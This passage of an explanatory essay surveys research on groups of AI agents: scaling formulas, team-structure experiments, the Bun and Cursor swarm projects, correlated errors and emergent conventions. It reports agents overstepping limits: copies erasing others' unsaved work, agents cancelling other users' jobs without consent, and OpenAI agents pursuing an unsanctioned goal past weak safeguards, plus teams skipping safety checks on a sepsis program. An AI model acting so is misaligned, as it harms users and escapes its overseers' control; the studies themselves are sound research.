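A well-organised group might also use its gains to improve itself. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways AI could contribute to its own progress. It can write better code and design better chips, which they compare to genetic evolution. It can produce proofs, tools and notes that later AIs build on, which resembles human culture. The third way, which they call cooperative, is through the division of labour. Einstein could specialise in physics because other people specialised in work such as growing food. Without them, he could not have developed general relativity, however many physics books he owned.

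For a population of AIs, the process would start when specialists finish the same work with less computing. The group uses the computing it saves to run more agents, and a larger group can support narrower specialists, who save more computing still. If 1,000 agents reorganised and needed 10% less computing for the same work, they could run another 111 agents. If every later reorganisation also saved 10%, the group would almost triple in ten rounds without any new hardware. If each round saved only half as much as the one before, total growth would level off at about 23%. Actual growth would depend on how long new kinds of useful specialist keep appearing, and on how much of the savings goes into coordinating them. Genewein and colleagues say it is unclear whether this process will be important for AI, and that one can argue either way.

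However, they describe most of the specialisation in today's groups as superficial, because the agents are generalists with different instructions, and the efficiency gains as often coming from working in parallel. If the drug company tells one copy to act as a chemist and another to act as a toxicologist, both still run on the same weights, and each token costs the same as before. Running them side by side saves time but not computing, so the company cannot afford any more agents. To do so, it would need a toxicologist that is cheaper to run than the generalist, or one that gets the answer right in fewer attempts.

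## Does adding agents make a group more capable?

Someone may add agents to a project to get the same result sooner, or to get a result that one agent could not produce. A group can finish sooner without being able to do anything that one agent could not. The gain in speed is also easier to calculate, because it depends mostly on how much of the work can be done in parallel.

### How much faster can a group finish?

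In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job that nobody can divide limits the benefit of extra processors. Let p be the share of a job that n workers can do side by side. If one worker takes a day over the whole job, the indivisible part still takes 1 − p of a day, and the rest takes p/n. The group is therefore faster than one worker by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

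When agents can share 90% of a job, ten of them finish it 5.3 times faster than one, and 1,000 finish it about 9.9 times faster. Even a billion agents would be less than 10 times faster than one. Sharing 99% of the job would help far more than adding agents, since 1,000 agents would then finish about 91 times faster than one.

Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people who get more processors usually take on bigger jobs. A firm with 1,000 separate contracts to check can divide almost all of the work, so 1,000 agents can check nearly 1,000 times as many contracts as one agent in the same time.

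The law also leaves out how workers hinder one another. Economists who study research often use a formula in which the rate of progress is proportional to L^λ, where L is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) usually lies between 0 and 1. They call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter, because researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's discoveries. If λ = 0.5, 100 times as many researchers make progress 10 times as fast. The formula puts no limit on the speed of progress, but at this value of λ each further tenfold gain takes another hundredfold increase in researchers.

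Both formulas describe adding workers, which is different from making each worker faster. An agent that thinks ten times faster also does the indivisible part ten times faster, without the interference that extra workers cause. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland used a thought experiment to explore this difference. They imagined a "slow corporation" that has only a week to improve its AI algorithms, while a normal company has a year. The slow corporation has fewer researchers but enough chips to match the normal company's total computing. Most people would expect it to achieve much less, because its staff have time for very few rounds of experiments, however many they run in each round. Greenblatt and Lifland argued that if losing time does so much harm, a company whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than people should gain a great deal, even without more chips.

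The argument favours a small, fast population over a large, slow one. A million copies at normal speed and 20,000 copies at 50 times normal speed do the same amount of thinking, but with λ = 0.5, the smaller group would make progress about seven times as fast. In practice the advantage is smaller, because chips run fast copies less efficiently and fast researchers still have to wait for experiments. The thought experiment also relies on intuitions about a kind of company that nobody has run.

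### Experiments on small teams

Anthropic published one of the first widely cited results in June 2025, when it described the research feature of its chatbot. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 planned a search and handed parts of it to several sub-agents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The sub-agents searched the web in parallel, each with its own context. On Anthropic's internal test, this system scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent. It did especially well on questions that split into many lookups, such as naming the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500.

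The team also used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent it beat. Anthropic reported that the team used about 15 times as many as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. On a separate web-browsing test, the number of tokens alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. The 90.2% gain could therefore have come partly from dividing the work and partly from using more tokens.

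Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They gave single agents and teams the same tools, the same instructions and the same maximum number of reasoning steps, which a team had to divide among its members. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task and structure.

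They compared four ways of organising a team. In the independent structure, agents worked alone and a program joined their answers together without comparing them. In the centralised one, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked what came back. In the decentralised one, all the agents debated with each other, and a hybrid added some direct conversation to the orchestrator. The results depended heavily on the task:

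| Task | Worst team structure, compared with one agent | Best team structure, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

The percentages are relative. In financial analysis, the average score rose from 34.9% for one agent to 63.1% for a team with an orchestrator. A single agent tended to search for news, then look at company filings, and run out of steps before it had gathered enough evidence. A team could examine several kinds of evidence at once.

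Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent made a wall of diorite, a type of stone, by looking up the recipe and moving six blocks onto a grid. An orchestrated team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, an inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third. The inventory check was unnecessary because every agent could already see the inventory. The team used up its allowance on messages about a task that needed only one agent.

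Teams also tended to do worse than one agent when the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Such tasks leave less room for improvement, but the agents still have to spend effort coordinating. Kim and colleagues tested models no newer than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so their scores are out of date, but the threshold may still hold. If it does, the tasks on which a team helps will keep changing, because each new model will succeed more than 45% of the time on more tasks.

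The paper's most quoted finding is that independent teams amplified errors 17.2-fold, while teams with an orchestrator amplified them 4.4-fold. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in records of the agents' activity, but they are easily misread as the increase in wrong answers. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents did. Teams whose work was checked did better on both measures.

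Computing was also matched less closely than it sounds. The researchers equalised the maximum number of steps, but by their measure of coordination overhead, independent teams still ran 58% above a single agent, and hybrid teams 515% above. This overhead makes the losses in Minecraft more striking and the gains in finance a little less so. The researchers could predict the best structure from properties of the task and the team in 87% of the cases they had held back, but their formula for predicting the score explained only about 37% of the variation.

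### From eight agents to a thousand

Kim and colleagues mainly varied team structure, while *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) varies team size, using software development tasks. The title refers to a 1975 book by the engineer Fred Brooks, who observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because the newcomers need training and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed.

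As the number of agents grew, the tokens used by each one fell, reached a minimum at about eight agents, and then rose. The team's total rose throughout. Since the agents work at the same time, tokens per agent are a rough guide to how long the job takes. Up to about eight agents, a larger team used more tokens but finished sooner. Beyond that, a larger team used more tokens and probably also took longer, which is almost exactly what Brooks observed.

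The best number of agents presumably depends on the job and on how the agents communicate. In a 2024 study, Chen Qian and colleagues connected more than a thousand agents in networks, where each agent revised work passed on by its neighbours. As they added agents, quality rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. But Kim and colleagues note that other researchers have found no universal pattern. They add that on short programming problems that a model can answer in one go, performance kept improving as teams grew to five agents, since one agent's mistake does not affect another's attempt. When agents act repeatedly in a changing environment, however, their understanding of it diverges, and later steps build on earlier mistakes.

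### Paying tokens for time

The philosopher Toby Ord gave a value of λ for AI agents in his essay *Swarm Scaling* (September 2026). He treats a swarm, a large group of agents working in parallel, as one more way to use computing power when running a model. In his main example, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 475*, four agents together needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so the group could in theory finish in half the time.

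If λ is the exponent for which n agents finish a task n^λ times as fast as one agent, then a task that takes one agent T tokens takes each member of the group T/n^λ tokens, and the whole group T × n^(1−λ). With λ = 0.5, a hundred agents finish in a tenth of the time and use ten times as many tokens in total. A million agents finish in a thousandth of the time and use a thousand times as many tokens.

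More generally, Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents is equivalent to giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. The shortfall grows as the number of agents increases. At those rates, 1,000 times as many agents would be equivalent to 27 to 125 times the tokens, and a million times as many would be equivalent to roughly 700 to 16,000 times. The million-fold figures are a very large extrapolation from the estimate.

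A developer in no hurry would do better to give the tokens to one agent. Ord had hoped that λ would be lower, because runaway improvement in AI would be less likely if adding agents helped little. Instead, agents seem to hinder each other about as much as human researchers do. Clark adds that λ could rise as developers learn to make agents cooperate, and the experiments on structure show that results depend heavily on how the agents are organised.

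Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents makes a group faster but does much less to help it solve harder problems, and that gains in the difficulty of problems it can solve may stop altogether. Naam thinks forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume far higher returns than experiments have found, but notes that the data are limited and the conclusion could change.

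Ord and Naam can both be right, because they measure different things. Ord converts extra agents into extra tokens for one agent, and extra tokens also have diminishing returns. Suppose that ten times the tokens adds five points to an agent's score on a hard test. Even with a λ of 0.5 to 0.7, each tenfold increase in agents would then add about 2.5 to 3.5 points, so a thousandfold increase would add only about 7.5 to 10.5.

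In Naam's example from AI research, OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Treating the extra tokens as extra labour would give a λ of about 0.1, but this is a poor estimate because experiments need chips as well as ideas, and researchers may have spent the tokens on better experiments or on something else. The example does show that the amount of AI activity in a company is a bad guide to how much research gets done.

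### The largest projects of 2026

Some of the year's projects used far more agents than the experiments did. One of them, the port of Bun, is unusually well documented. Bun runs software written in JavaScript, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. Bun contained 535,496 lines of code in 1,448 files. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Claude did the work in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so the account is also good publicity for its model.

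Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with one copy of Claude how to translate typical passages, and Claude turned the conversation into a guide for the other copies. After a trial with three files, four groups of 16 copies handled the rest. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made corrections.

About two minutes after the full run started, copies began to interfere with each other. They shared a folder, and some used commands that set aside or erased everyone's unsaved changes, so Sumner banned those commands. At another point, one copy's search froze the disk for minutes. Shared equipment limits a group much as work that can't be divided does in Amdahl's law.

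None of the translated code worked at first. The compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, reported about 16,000 errors. The copies sorted the errors by part of the program and divided them among themselves, then did the same with failed tests. They spent about three of the 11 days writing the code and the rest getting it to work.

Bun says the tokens cost about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed a year to do the same work. Sixty-four copies working for 11 days make 704 agent-days, close to the number of days three engineers work in a year. By this crude comparison, a copy did about as much in a day as an engineer, although it worked 24 hours a day and many of the copies were reviewing. The project finished quickly mainly because many copies worked on it around the clock.

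A port suits this approach unusually well because the old program specifies what each new file should do, and Bun already had tests containing more than a million checks. Cursor, which makes programming tools, gave its agents less guidance. They had to build SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual without seeing the original code. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* compares two designs for the swarm, using the same models and time limit.

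In both designs, planner agents divided the job and worker agents wrote the code. In the old one, planners had no information about each other and duplicated components, while workers kept editing the same files. In one run, agents made 68,000 sets of changes in about two hours, producing more than 70,000 conflicts between them. One file, edited by 1,173 agents, accounted for 7,771 of these conflicts, and Cursor stopped the run.

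The new design made planners record their decisions in shared documents, sent each conflict to a neutral agent and broke up files that had grown too large. With the same model, a four-hour run produced fewer than a thousand conflicts. After four hours, the new swarms passed 73% to 85% of the tests, compared with 11% to 77% for the old ones, and all the new swarms later reached 100%. With one combination of models, both designs eventually passed every test, but the old swarm wrote 64,305 lines of code and the new one wrote 9,908.

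Better organisation therefore made a large difference to a group of unchanged models. The experiment does not show that a swarm beats one agent. Cursor also ran two models alone but graded those runs only informally, and Lin says both would probably do well.

Cursor found that dividing roles between different models reduced costs. When GPT-5.5 did all the planning and all the work, the project cost $10,565. With Opus 4.8 as planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker, it cost $1,339, and the quality was similar. Once an expensive model has made the main design decisions, cheaper ones can carry them out. This kind of specialisation requires a group with more than one model.

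In mathematics, the largest group of agents worked on a single problem. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents in September. The blogger Noah Smith, in his introduction to Naam's essay, links a swarm of that size to OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI proved that a solution can break down in finite time in a version of the equations with an outside force. According to a VentureBeat headline, the company could not rule out that it had benefited from a researcher's private data. Even without that doubt, one success with 10,000 agents does not show whether 100 would have been enough.

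The hundreds of papers that OpenAI released in October are another kind of large-scale parallel work, in which almost every problem had a single agent working on it. In a similar case listed by Genewein and colleagues, OpenAI's systems found nearly a thousand flaws in Linux that could give an ordinary user control of a machine, and drafted repairs for them. Such searches come close to Gustafson's ideal because agents can usually work on one flaw or theorem without waiting for results on another.

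### Can a group beat one agent with the same computing?

A single agent with enough time could do everything a group does, one part after another, by writing itself notes, clearing its context and starting each part fresh. With the same total number of tokens, it would take longer, but it is not obvious why it should do worse. If a group produces better work with the same number of tokens, the reason must be something that single agents fail to do in practice.

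Lin suspects that a swarm succeeds more because each agent has less to keep in its context than because the agents work at the same time. An agent that does a whole project alone has to remember the overall plan while it works on details, so it may lose sight of the plan or do the details badly. In a swarm, a planner that never writes code does not fill its context with code, and a worker can ignore everything except its own piece. If Lin is right, better memory for single agents would remove much of the group's advantage.

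Splitting a context among agents can also hurt performance. Kim and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a single agent keeps its whole history in one place, while a team has to compress what it knows into messages. This compression may do little harm to a financial report, because a summary of a company's filings is nearly as useful as the filings. It is more of a problem in Minecraft, where each step depends on exactly what has just happened.

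Studies of debate are another fair test. In a debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The natural comparison is self-consistency, in which one model answers the question many times and the most common answer is chosen. Kim and colleagues cite work by Smit and others in which debate did not reliably beat this simpler method. Both methods use many attempts, so the comparison isolates the effect of conversation, which added little reliable benefit.

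The evidence is mixed when groups and single agents use the same amount of computing. The finance results show the clearest gain, Ord's figures show a loss in exchange for speed, and the Minecraft results show a loss with no offsetting benefit. Anthropic's experiment, the Bun port and the Cursor project did not include a single agent given the same amount of computing. Genewein and colleagues call it an open research question how much groups of copies can gain from different instructions and contexts, beyond what they gain from working in parallel.

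### When copies make the same mistakes

A crowd's average guess is often better than a typical member's because the members' errors partly cancel out. They cancel only if the errors differ. Suppose n agents each estimate a quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ (rho). A ρ of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and a ρ of 1 means that they are identical. The average of the n estimates is then as accurate as the average of

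n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ and stops.

| Correlation ρ | 10 agents are worth | 100 agents are worth | 1,000 agents are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the first ten copies provide most of the benefit that any number could. A developer would then gain more from halving the correlation than from adding another million copies. Correlated errors also limit voting, and a large mistaken majority may persuade people that its answer must be right.

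Using models from different companies only partly solves this problem, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim et al., 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one collection of test results, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Models that shared a developer or a design made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models also made similar mistakes when they shared neither. Better models may therefore be worse at correcting one another's remaining mistakes.

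The same year, Liwei Jiang and colleagues found a similar sameness in models' answers to questions with no right answer. For their paper *Artificial Hivemind*, they collected about 26,000 open-ended requests and examined how much the replies varied. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the metaphors described time as either a river or a weaver. Asking 1,000 agents the same question will therefore not produce 1,000 original ideas.

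Neither study measures ρ for a working group of agents. Sixty per cent agreement on wrong answers is not a correlation of 0.6. Both studies gave every model the same question and context, whereas agents on a project usually have different documents and instructions. The type of model also matters. In the study of scientific hypotheses by Bao and colleagues, reasoning models were much more varied than ordinary chat models.

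The Bun port is a practical test of whether one copy of a model can catch another copy's mistakes. Sumner gave the reviewers only the code changes, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote them, and told them to assume the code was wrong. In one case, the new code handed a piece of memory to another program to deal with later, but released that memory immediately. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer with the same weights explained why it would crash and suggested a fix.

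So two copies can disagree usefully if they have different information and different jobs. But 19 known faults in the port still got through, and most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one, a line that checked for an error also did some necessary work. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust runs this kind of check only in test versions of the program, so the finished product skipped the work. Two reviewers and a million checks missed the fault, and more reviewers of the same kind probably would have too.

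Cursor tried to make its reviewers differ. Some saw a worker's full record, some only the result, and some only the finished code. Others ran on different models. No single kind caught everything, but Lin writes that "decorrelated lenses stack", meaning that reviewers that miss different things catch more together. Lin believes this contributed greatly to the new swarm's quality, though Cursor changed several things at once and did not measure the effect of review separately.

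Averages and votes also matter less when someone can check an answer. A group looking for a proof or a software flaw needs only one member to succeed. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 attempts make at least one success almost certain. If the check is sound, the other 999 agents can all make the same mistake without doing any harm.

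Copies still have to differ enough for one of them to find the answer. More attempts will help if an agent failed because it chose the wrong approach from a hundred reasonable ones, but not if the problem requires an idea that the model never proposes. A developer cannot easily tell from a record of failures which of these happened. One way to find out is to give some of the copies a hint, a new tool, or another model's notes, and see whether any of them make progress.

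## Do AI agents form organisations that nobody designed?

In most experiments on teams of agents, a person decides how many agents there are, what each one does and which of them can exchange messages. Human groups also develop habits and roles that nobody planned. For example, strangers in a crowded corridor start keeping to one side, and one person in an office ends up always fixing the printer. A stable feature of a group, such as a convention, a role or a shared aim, is emergent if no person or prompt specified it. If groups of AI agents develop emergent features, tests of a single agent may not reveal them.

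### What would count as evidence

Language models learn from text about committees, companies and governments, so they can write as though they belonged to one. An agent in a group may declare itself the project manager and call a meeting. The transcript will look like the minutes of an organisation even if no agent acts on anything another has written, and a single model could produce much the same text by writing a play about an office.

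It is also hard to tell whether copies of one model have organised themselves, because they can all do the same thing without any contact. Even models from different developers tend to describe time as a river or a weaver without having formed a convention. A thousand copies might likewise share an aim because of their training.

Good evidence has to show that the agents affect one another. A researcher can test agents alone and check that the pattern is missing, or scramble the records of who did what and check that it disappears. A convention should also last and survive some disturbance. A high team score is weaker evidence, since a team can beat one agent by making more attempts. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) argues for tests that measure the information agents' actions provide together but not separately.

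### How a convention forms

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used a simple game to look for conventions. A computer repeatedly picks two agents at random from a population of 24, and each chooses a letter from the same list of ten. Both agents gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent has a record of its last five turns. Its instructions do not mention a wider population, and it earns nothing extra if the whole population agrees.

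The populations still reached agreement. With three of the four models, nearly all the agents were using the same letter after about 15 rounds. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 agreed at a similar speed. A mathematical model whose agents only remember and repeat names produces almost the same curve, so the result can be explained without assuming that the agents imitate human society. This also means that a population can form a convention even if its members are not very intelligent.

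When the list contained the whole alphabet, populations settled on A, because individual agents already preferred it. Surprisingly, populations also favoured certain letters when individual agents had no preference. When offered only Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 with no history chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance, but populations of the same agents tended to settle on M.

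Ashery and colleagues traced the bias to the third turn. After one success, an agent almost always repeated its letter, and after one failure it almost always switched, whichever letter it had started with. But after two failures, agents that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. This gave M a small lead, so agents succeeded with M more often and became more likely to use it again.

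A standard test of a single agent with no history would have missed this bias. But the bias was not entirely a property of the group, because each agent's response to two failures was already lopsided. A tester could have found it in one agent by supplying the right history. This is hard in practice because a group produces far more histories than a tester would think to try.

The researchers also tried to overturn a settled convention by adding committed agents, which always used the other letter. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to change the convention. Among AI agents, the necessary share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population was using. The 2% figure is one agent in a population of 48. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

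The percentages come from 2023 and 2024 models choosing between meaningless letters, so they are unlikely to apply to current agents doing real work. The range is still a reason for caution for anyone who runs a large population of copies, because how easily a few compromised agents can change the behaviour of the rest may depend on quirks of the model that nobody has measured.

### How roles form

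Unlike a convention, a division of labour requires agents to act differently from one another. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studies a game in which a group does worse if its agents all act alike. Each agent proposes a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, do not know how many others there are, and are told only whether the total was too high or too low.

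Suppose the target is 100 and ten agents all guess 15, for a total of 150. If they all drop to 5, the total is 50, and they can swing between too high and too low for a long time. The group does better if some agents keep the same guess while others adjust, but nobody assigns these roles. Groups of people solve the game by falling into them.

Riedl ran 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents with three kinds of instructions. A third of the groups received only the rules. In another third, each agent also had a persona, with an occupation, a personality and values. The rest had personas and an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

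To look for coordination, Riedl measured synergy, which is information that several agents' guesses provide jointly but not individually. For example, if flipping either of two switches changes a light, the position of one switch tells you nothing about whether the light is on unless you also know the position of the other. Riedl compared the real records with shuffled ones. One shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess, which destroys any roles. Another shifted the agents' records in time, which preserves each agent's habits but breaks the connection between agents.

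All three kinds of group showed some synergy, but the effect was weak. On one of the main measures, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual statistical test, fewer than the roughly 5% that would pass by chance. The evidence for synergy comes from pooling the groups and from a second measure that agreed with the first.

Personas made the agents behave in more consistently different ways, and the instruction to think about others increased this further. The guesses of three agents reliably helped to predict the group's next error only when the agents had that instruction. Even so, these groups did not find the target significantly more often than the others. Across all the groups, synergy and similarity between agents predicted success only in combination. A group apparently needs members who contribute different things and agree on the goal.

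The experiment also shows that transcripts can easily mislead. One agent justified its guess by its experience of "corraling cattle or wrangling numbers", which just reflects its persona. The evidence for roles comes from the numbers the agents chose. Whether the roles count as undesigned is partly a matter of degree. Riedl wrote the instruction that made agents consider one another, but no instruction assigned any agent a role.

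Larger groups were less likely to succeed. In a preliminary set of 7,150 groups, each extra member reduced the odds of success by about 8%, so a group of 15 had just over a third of the odds of a group of three.

### Two million agents with nothing to do together

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than two million members by April 2026. Its agents browse, write posts and comment on each other's, and no one gives them a joint task. If a large number of agents is enough to produce organisation, it should appear there.

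*Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the society was collectively intelligent, meaning that it could do better than its best member working alone. This is a much lower bar than Bostrom's. Because most ordinary conversations have no known right answer to judge them against, the researchers created "probing agents", accounts that looked like any other but posted problems with known answers, and watched how the other agents responded.

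The hardest problems came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. The second test was a simple sum, but other probing agents had put the necessary facts in separate comments. The third test required no reasoning. A post gave a number and a rule, such as counting up in twos, and the next agent only had to write the number that followed.

| Test | Posts | Posts with no reply from other agents | What the replies contained |
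|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | a correct answer to 4 of the 35 questions that received comments |
| Sums with scattered facts | 103 | 90.3% | 11 correct answers in 12 attempts |
| Counting | 50 | 70% | 6 correct continuations in 17 replies |

Single models scored 7.0% (GPT-5.2) and 15.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) on the exam questions, while Moltbook's agents answered about 0.2% correctly. Most of that difference comes from questions that received no comments, because an agent on a social network can scroll past a question, while a model has to respond when a researcher sends it one. On the 35 questions that did receive comments, the two models answered five and seven correctly and Moltbook's agents answered four, a difference too small to mean much.

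About three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, often praising the question without trying to answer it. Reading a thread as a whole never produced more correct answers than looking for one good comment. When the researchers removed the explicit answers and gave the remaining discussion to nine models as a hint, three improved, five got worse and one stayed the same.

Li and colleagues concluded that the agents lacked interaction rather than ability. Nearly every agent that tried to combine the scattered facts succeeded, which supports this conclusion. The same pattern appeared beyond the experiment, across the platform, where popular posts attracted more agents but each agent usually replied once and did not return. The researchers compare the result to a bulletin board, where everyone pins up a notice and few people read the others.

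The study shows that a crowd of capable agents does not organise itself merely because it is large. It is weaker evidence of what the agents could do if they had a reason to organise. Most people on a human social network would also ignore a stranger's exam question, even though people can run universities.

### A village of a few agents

The organisation AI Digest launched the AI Village in April 2025 with only four agents. Each had its own computer, they shared a group chat, and they returned to the same project day after day while the public watched. Their first task was to raise money for charity. The agents agreed on a charity, divided up jobs such as running a fundraising page and a social media account, and raised about $2,000.

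Nobody had told each agent which job to take, so this division of labour meets the definition of emergence better than anything the researchers found on Moltbook. It was also fragile, with one agent doing much of the useful work. Viewers could send the agents suggestions, so the arrangement was not entirely their own. During a later project, the agents spent hours on a nonexistent contact list because they believed another agent's claim that it existed.

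### Was it a civilisation?

In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents in separate runs found one another and worked together towards a goal their developers had not set, as Clark describes in *Import AI 471*. Dwarkesh Patel's account of the episode, *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, was very popular and started an argument about its vocabulary. Patel described three successive "secret AI civilizations" and wrote that agents wanted things, became excited and died.

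The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who studies consciousness, called Dwarkesh Patel's account dangerously misleading. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, quotes Seth's argument at length and agrees with it. Seth holds that agents experience nothing and follow their code much as water runs down a slope. On this view, Patel's language draws attention away from OpenAI's weak safeguards, gives a false idea of why the agents acted as they did, and encourages people to demand rights for software.

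*How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, asked researchers to drop loaded terms such as "suicide" when they mean that an agent shut down. In *Not a civilisation, an organ*, the blogger @billt (2026) suggested thinking of a swarm as something like a kidney, a collection of specialised cells that performs a function. On this view, the agents had no motives beyond the task people gave them and did not ask what to do next when it was over.

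The other side thinks that people can predict agents better by describing them in human terms. Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, points out that a chess player learns more from hearing that a program is protecting its king than from hearing that it is multiplying numbers. People also talk about what Amazon wants without believing that the company has feelings. Someone who expects agents to behave roughly like people will expect them to cooperate, take on different roles and sometimes refuse to join in, whereas someone who thinks of them as ordinary programs needs a separate explanation for each of these behaviours. Goedecke adds that human terms need not excuse anyone, since OpenAI would be just as responsible if a group of its interns had done the same thing.

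Hurley found that people's employers did not predict which side they took. Henry Shevlin, another philosopher at Google DeepMind, disagreed with Kasirzadeh and warned that people who see these systems only as tools will underestimate how active and capable they are.

Much of this dispute is about whether a single agent has a mind, but "civilisation" describes a group. A group can be highly organised even if its members understand very little. In *Minsky's Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*, Ananthaswamy (2026) gives the example of African termites, which are a few millimetres long but build nests six or seven metres high. Ananthaswamy thinks the argument over wording should not distract from the factual question of whether interaction allowed the agents to do something complex and unexpected that one of them would probably not have managed alone.

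Seth could therefore be right about experience while Patel is right that the agents had organised themselves. An organ is not a very good comparison either, because a kidney serves the body it belongs to, while these agents worked towards an end that the people in charge of them had not chosen, even if they pursued it because of tasks that people had set. "Civilisation" claims too much, since it suggests lasting institutions and a way of life, and the whole episode took a few months. "Organisation" would have conveyed the important part without starting the argument about minds.

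### When nobody takes responsibility

Emergent patterns can also make a group worse. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané showed that people are less likely to help in an emergency when they believe others are present, an effect known as diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in teams of AI agents.

In the main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people. Treating 27 and discharging the rest would cost an average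 of $1,445 a patient, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager divided it among eight programmers, all copies of the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, teams' programs caught sepsis less often than a single agent's, by an average of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the two weakest. But when the agents built a system for recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points.

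The agents were still careful with their own work, and each programmer finished its part and kept to it. But teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, to notice that it was missing sick patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. The researchers counted a team as having run the test if any of its nine agents did, yet teams still ran it less often than single agents. These three differences accounted statistically for 84% of the gap in the sepsis experiment. In the news experiment the explanation worked consistently for only one model, so diffusion of responsibility is probably only part of the explanation.

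A group chat helped the two most capable models somewhat with the sepsis program, but having agents review one another's work did not close the gap, even when their instructions emphasised safety. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change anyone's code, worked well for three of the five models. The most reliable fix combined a safety lead with a written statement of the safety requirements, which the manager gave to everyone. Srinivasan and colleagues think the statement, unlike the lead, worked by making each programmer more cautious about its own part. They tested only Anthropic's models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

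### When every agent has its own user

Unlike the sepsis teams, which had a common employer, the agents in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) work for different people but depend on the same resource. In one of the paper's four settings, four to 16 researchers each have an agent with a queue of jobs, and all the jobs draw on one overnight computing budget that is too small to run them all. The agents can message each other about which jobs matter most.

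Teams running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single coordinator acting for everyone. Participation also fell sharply as teams grew. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four took some action, but only 10% did in teams of 16, so the average number of active agents per team fell from about 2.6 to about 1.6.

Some agents took charge without being asked. Agents running OpenAI's and Alibaba's models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs about four to seven times a night without the consent of those users' agents, while Opus 5 never did. Nights with such interference usually ended with more valuable work completed. A group can evidently acquire a boss that nobody appointed and benefit on average, although users whose jobs are cancelled lose out. Adding an official lead also improved the results, and when the lead was told to rank jobs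 by value, small and medium-sized teams did better than the coordinator.

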